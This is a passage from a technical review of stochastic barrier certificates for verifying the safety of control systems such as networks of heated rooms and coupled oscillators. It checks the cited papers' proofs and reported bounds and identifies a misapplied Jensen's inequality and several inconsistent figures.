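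The mathematical argument is sound for fixed forbidden sets, but some of the reported numbers cannot be right. In one test, an oscillator's two state variables may each start anywhere between −5 and 5 and must stay between −7 and 7. The reported probability of staying safe for 15 steps is at least 0.99, but if both variables start at 5, the printed equations take the second to about −7.5 in a single step. If the one-variable system's printed noise level of 0.01 is a variance, as the notation suggests, that system has about a 10 percent chance of being outside the safe region at step 15 alone, which contradicts the reported lower bound of 0.96 for staying safe over 15 steps.

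Other research covers when a certificate must exist. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, studies systems without a control input that must reach a target while staying safe, with no time limit. The basic certificate is at most 1 on the target and at most 0 outside the safe set. Everywhere else, its expected next value must exceed its present value by a fixed factor. Its value at the start is then a lower bound on the probability of success. The certificate is therefore useful for rules that require something to happen, which the automata-based method handles poorly.

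Xue proves that if the true probability is strictly above a chosen threshold at every starting state, then a polynomial certificate for that threshold exists, under a version of the conditions with one extra constant. A sum-of-squares search of high enough degree will find it, but the result gives no upper bound on the degree needed. The result holds only if the noise spreads the next state smoothly and cannot carry the system out of a bounded region in one step, which rules out normally distributed noise. In two examples with two state variables, Xue certified success probabilities of 0.83 with degree 16, where simulation gave 0.8445, and 0.55 with degree 18, where simulation gave 0.5815.

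Chen and colleagues give a similar certificate for a fixed number of steps. In their example, a degree-14 certificate guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.6080, while the true value was 0.7708.

Better software has also helped. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolbox tested on more than 30 cases with up to six state variables. The toolbox searches for polynomials of degree up to 30. It was 5 to 1,000 times faster than its closest competitor according to the main text, but up to four orders of magnitude faster according to the abstract. It checks systems whose behaviour is already fixed and handles only normally distributed noise that is added to the next state.

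The toolbox can also build certificates that are constant within each cell of a grid. These consistently did better than polynomial certificates, and they gave a useful bound for a unicycle model with four state variables where the polynomial search found none. Some of the recent progress therefore comes from using a grid, which certificates were meant to avoid.

### When the model is unknown

Salamati, Nejati, Zamani and others have developed data-driven certificates for systems whose function f or noise distribution is unknown. They impose the conditions at sampled states and add a margin to cover the states in between. Setting the margin requires a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change between states. The guarantee also holds only with a stated level of confidence, because the samples may be unrepresentative. Chen and colleagues point to a related approach in which the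 noise distribution is unknown but belongs to a known set of candidates. In their 2026 paper on moving obstacles, Mazouz and colleagues object that existing data-driven certificates, including those from Zamani's group, do not explicitly change over time. They credit their own tighter bounds to using certificates that do.

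## Does the method extend to large networks?

A search for one polynomial that covers a whole network quickly becomes too large. For 1,000 heated rooms with one temperature each, a general polynomial of degree 2 has about 500,000 coefficients, and one of degree 4 has about 42 billion. For 100 coupled oscillators, a polynomial of degree 8 has about 350 billion coefficients, compared with nine for one in a single variable.

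In *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates* (2021; journal version 2022), Anand, Lavaei and Zamani search for a small certificate for each part of the network and then combine them. They use the same automaton method as before to split rules about the order of events into tasks, so the new question is whether the combined function is a valid certificate for each task.

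### One certificate per part

Each part i of the network has its own state xᵢ, input uᵢ and random disturbance. It also receives an influence vᵢ from its neighbours, such as the temperatures of the rooms next door, and sends them an output yᵢ. A sub-barrier certificate is a non-negative function Bᵢ of the part's own state such that:

- Bᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ αᵢ‖yᵢ‖² for every state;
- Bᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ γᵢ on the part's starting set;
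- Bᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ βᵢ on the part's forbidden set;
- for every state there is an input uᵢ such that, whatever the influence vᵢ, the expected next value of Bᵢ is at most the largest of κᵢBᵢ(xᵢ), ρᵢ‖vᵢ‖² and cᵢ, with κᵢ below 1.

The double bars stand for the largest absolute value in a list of numbers. The general definition allows increasing functions in place of the multipliers αᵢ, κᵢ and ρᵢ, but both of the paper's tests use constants.

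The fourth condition must hold for any influence, so an engineer can search for each Bᵢ separately. The first condition then limits the influence by keeping ‖yⱼ‖² at or below Bⱼ/αⱼ, so part j can send a large output only when Bⱼ is large. Part j therefore adds at most (ρᵢ/αⱼ)Bⱼ to the limit on Bᵢ, and the ratio ρᵢ/αⱼ is the gain from j to i.

The small-gain condition requires the gains around every loop of connected parts to multiply to less than 1, so that an influence shrinks on its way round. Suppose the gain from part 1 to part 2 is 2 and the gain back is 0.4. The product is 0.8, which satisfies the condition even though one gain exceeds 1. Dividing the second part's certificate by 2.2 changes the gains to about 0.91 and 0.88, both below 1. Whenever the small-gain condition holds, suitable scale factors σᵢ exist, and the proposed network certificate is the largest rescaled local one:

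B(x) = maxᵢ Bᵢ(xᵢ)/σᵢ.

According to the paper's Theorem 4.4, the expected next value of B is at most the larger of κB(x) and c, for some κ below 1. The network's γ, β and c are the largest of the rescaled local values, and none of them grows with the number of parts, so a thousand identical rooms get the same bound as one room.

In *Compositional Construction of Safety Controllers for Networks of Continuous-Space POMDPs* (2021), Jahanshahi, Lavaei and Zamani adapt the local conditions to controllers that receive only noisy measurements. Each controller computes its input from an estimate of the state, and the condition must hold for every true state. They test the approach on adaptive cruise control.

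### A thousand rooms and a hundred oscillators

In the first test, 1,000 rooms form a ring, and each exchanges heat with its two neighbours, with a heater at 45 °C and with outside air at −15 °C. The rooms start between 19.5 and 20 °C and must stay between 17 and 23 °C for a run of 10 states. Each heater responds only to its own room's temperature. The search for a quadratic certificate that all the rooms share took about 10 seconds. Every gain between neighbours is 0.998, which is below 1, so the small-gain condition holds for any number of rooms.

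The second test uses 100 Kuramoto oscillators, a standard model of coupled oscillators that tend to synchronize. Each has a phase between 0 and 360 degrees and influences all the others. Oscillators that start between 80 and 100 degrees must avoid the ranges 0 to 12 and 168 to 180. Those that start between 260 and 280 must avoid 180 to 192 and 348 to 360. The model contains sines, which are not polynomials, so Anand and colleagues replaced each sine with its extreme value, 1 or −1. The two searches took one minute and 20 seconds.

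| Test | γ | β | c | Steps | Printed safety bound | Bound from the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rooms | 0.13 | 4.4 | 0.0139 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.943 |
| Oscillators, start at 80–100° | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.0083 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.943 |
| Oscillators, start at 260–280° | 0.017 | 1 | 0.0162 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.891 |

The last column uses the formula 1 − (1 − γ/β)(1 − c/β)^T for the chance of failure. The paper gives a failure bound of 0.054 for the rooms, which matches eight steps instead of nine. It then rounds the safety bound up from 0.946 to 0.95, and also rounds 0.891 up to 0.9.

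For the oscillators, the paper's theorem uses a second formula, which gives 0.942 and 0.886. The first formula is still justified here because the expected next value of B is at most the larger of κB and c, which is a tighter limit than their sum. All these figures depend on B being a valid certificate for the network.

### What counts as failure

The paper defines the network's forbidden set as the states in which every part is in its own forbidden set at once, so a building with 999 freezing rooms and one comfortable room is not in this set. Anand's 2023 doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, *Formal Analysis of Control Systems via Inductive Approaches*, which Zamani supervised, uses the same definition and local conditions.

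The largest-value construction can also cover the case where only one part is unsafe. If only part i is unsafe, B is at least βᵢ/σᵢ. When these rescaled thresholds are equal for all parts, as they are in both tests, a bound on the chance that B reaches their shared value also bounds the chance that any part becomes unsafe.

When the thresholds differ, the theorem uses the largest one, so a part with a lower threshold can become unsafe without B reaching the largest. Suppose two parts have rescaled thresholds of 1 and 4, γ is 0.1 and c is 0. The theorem's failure bound is 0.1/4 = 0.025. To cover the case where either part alone becomes unsafe, an engineer must use the smaller threshold, which gives a bound of 0.1/1 = 0.1.

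### The expected maximum

The proof of Theorem 4.4 has a more serious problem. It cites Jensen's inequality to claim that the expected value of the largest local certificate is at most the largest of their expected values, but for a maximum, Jensen's inequality gives the reverse. For example, if two fair coins are each worth 0 or 1, each has an expected value of 0.5, but the larger of the two values is 1 in three cases out of four, so its expected value is 0.75. The two sides are equal only if the same local certificate is the largest in every outcome.

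The proof needs the direction of Jensen's inequality that holds for concave functions. The theorem does require maxᵢ σᵢ⁻¹ to be concave, but that is a function of a single number, and its concavity does not make the maximum over many certificates concave. When all scale factors equal 1, for example, maxᵢ σᵢ⁻¹ is a straight line and therefore concave, while the maximum over the certificates is a convex function of their values.

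A small example shows that the theorem itself is false. Suppose 100 unconnected parts all start at 0. At each step, a part at 0 jumps to 1 with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and a part at 1 returns to 0. Let 1 be the forbidden state and Bᵢ equal part i's state. Every local condition holds with γ = 0, β = 1 and c = 0.01, so the theorem gives a bound of 0.01 on the chance that B reaches 1 in one step. The true chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

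The bound still holds in this example for the narrower event that all parts are unsafe together, since that requires the first part to be unsafe. This argument does not extend to connected parts, because a large disturbance in one can spread to others.

The effect is also large in the 1,000-room test. The printed certificate, 0.7659T² − 30.24T + 298.5, is lowest near 19.74 °C. The paper does not specify the noise distribution. If the noise is standard normal, with the model's scaling of 0.1, it adds about 0.008 on average to each room's certificate when the rooms are near that temperature. But the largest addition among the 1,000 rooms averages about 0.09, more than six times the allowance c = 0.0139.

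The same function can still serve as a network certificate if c is larger. In the worst case, every room is about 0.8 °C below the temperature at which the certificate is lowest. An approximate calculation for this case gives c ≈ 0.27, and the guarantee, computed from γ + cT divided by the threshold 4.4, falls from about 0.94 to about 0.41. For a quadratic certificate with normal noise, the largest addition to c grows only with the logarithm of the number of rooms, so a moderate increase in c may be enough to repair the construction.

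The printed argument does not prove the printed bound, but the true chance that the rooms become unsafe is negligible. With standard normal noise, the printed controller keeps each room close to 19.6 °C, with a typical deviation of about 0.17 °C, and the nearest limit is about 2.5 °C away.

The room test's constants also conflict, whatever the noise. The lowest point of Bᵢ must lie between 17 and 23 °C, because Bᵢ is at least 4.4 outside that range. The first local condition requires Bᵢ to be at least 5 × 10⁻⁵T² there, so its minimum is at least 0.0144. If a room and its neighbours are all at that temperature, the expected next value of Bᵢ cannot be below this minimum. But the fourth condition requires it to be at most 0.99Bᵢ, 0.998Bᵢ or 0.0139, all of which are smaller, so no function can meet these conditions. Measuring temperatures from the lowest point instead of from 0 °C would remove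 this particular conflict.

Nejati, Soudjani and Zamani (2020) take the same faulty step in an earlier paper, *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems*. They study networks in which each controller switches between a few modes, such as heater settings. When no single certificate works for every mode, they give each mode its own and require the controller to stay in a mode for a minimum number of steps, so that any rise in the certificate at a switch has time to shrink. They combine the local certificates with the same maximum and the same use of Jensen's inequality.

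Nejati and colleagues report a safety bound of 0.87 for 1,000 rooms over 10 steps, although their constants give 0.862. For 500 parts with two state variables each, they report a bound of 0.86 over 100 steps. In the second test, the printed local certificates do not meet the required conditions. If a part and its neighbour are at the origin, the first mode moves the part to an average position of (−0.9, 0.5), where its certificate is about 0.2, but the condition requires an expected value of at most 5.4 × 10⁻⁶.

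### Adding local certificates

A sum avoids the error because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on each other. Nejati, Soudjani and Zamani used an additive approach for continuous-time systems in *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Functions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2020). Anand objects that the paper's small-gain conditions require each part to behave almost linearly.

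Anand, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems*, add certificates in discrete time under a different condition. Each part's certificate may rise or fall by an amount that depends on what the part receives and sends:

E[Bᵢ at the next step] − Bᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ qᵢ(vᵢ, yᵢ),

where qᵢ is a quadratic expression. In a typical case, a strong influence from the neighbours permits a rise, while a large output of the part's own requires a fall. A matrix inequality then checks that the expressions qᵢ add up to at most zero for all possible outputs, given how the parts are connected. If they do, the sum of the local certificates cannot rise in expectation. This proof is sound.

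The matrix inequality also replaces the check of every loop, which is hard to do systematically in a large network whose gains are not all below 1. In general, the computation needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of parts, but for some sparse networks it grows only in proportion to that number. Anand and colleagues choose the local certificates and the expressions qᵢ together. Their algorithm alternates between a separate search for each part and a check of the whole network, so an engineer doesn't have to start again when a first set of certificates fails that check.

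A drawback of using a sum is that the constants accumulate. With local thresholds of 1, the sum is certain to reach N only when all N parts are unsafe at once, and the bound on the probability of that event is the average of the γᵢ. One unsafe part guarantees only that the sum is at least 1. In a network of 300 rooms with γᵢ = 0.0594, the sum can start as high as 17.8. The bound is then 0.0594 for all rooms being unsafe together and 17.8/150, or about 0.12, for at least half of them. For at least one unsafe room, the bound is 17.8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If each part also has an allowance cᵢ for noise, the allowances add up in the same way.

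Another sound option is to add the failure probabilities instead of the certificates. If each room's bound holds for as long as its neighbours stay in the safe range, the chance that any room fails is at most the sum of the individual bounds. For 1,000 rooms with a bound of 0.057 each, the sum is 57, which is useless as a bound on a probability. But the exponential certificate in the first worked example had a bound of 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹, and for 1,000 parts with that bound the sum is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Tight local certificates could therefore make large networks manageable without one certificate for the whole network.

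### Networks and infinite runs

The additive paper also covers ω-regular rules for infinite runs. It uses a Streett automaton, which has pairs of state sets E and F. The automaton accepts an infinite run if, for each pair, the run visits E only finitely often or F infinitely often. Anand and colleagues ignore F and try to prove that the run visits each E only finitely often, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

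A run can visit E infinitely often only if it keeps going round some loop of the automaton. Suppose one task on that loop has a certificate with c = 0 and γ below the threshold β. On each trip, the run completes that task with probability at most γ/β, however long it takes. The probability of n trips is therefore at most (γ/β)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Even a weak certificate can prove that the run eventually stops going round the loop with probability 1. If no task on the loop has a certificate, the method instead bounds the probability that the run visits E more than once.

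The test uses 300 rooms in a ring, with noise proportional to each room's temperature. The key task is to move from a state where every room is between 17 and 18 °C to one where every room is at or below 15 °C. The search took up to 240 seconds and produced a certificate of degree 4 with γ = 0.0594 per room. From this, the paper concludes that the network obeys its rule with probability 1. The printed network totals of 59.4 and 1,000 are for 1,000 rooms, but their ratio is the same for 300.

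The larger difficulty is the requirement that c = 0. When all rooms have the same temperature T, the printed constants require the expected sum of the certificates to fall by about 2 × 10⁻⁵T² per room. No certificate can satisfy this, because the sum would have to fall even at the temperature where the certificate is already at its minimum. If the noise is normally distributed, the bound of 0.0594 on the probability of ever reaching the cold region is also false, because the noise will eventually push the system there, as in the first worked example.
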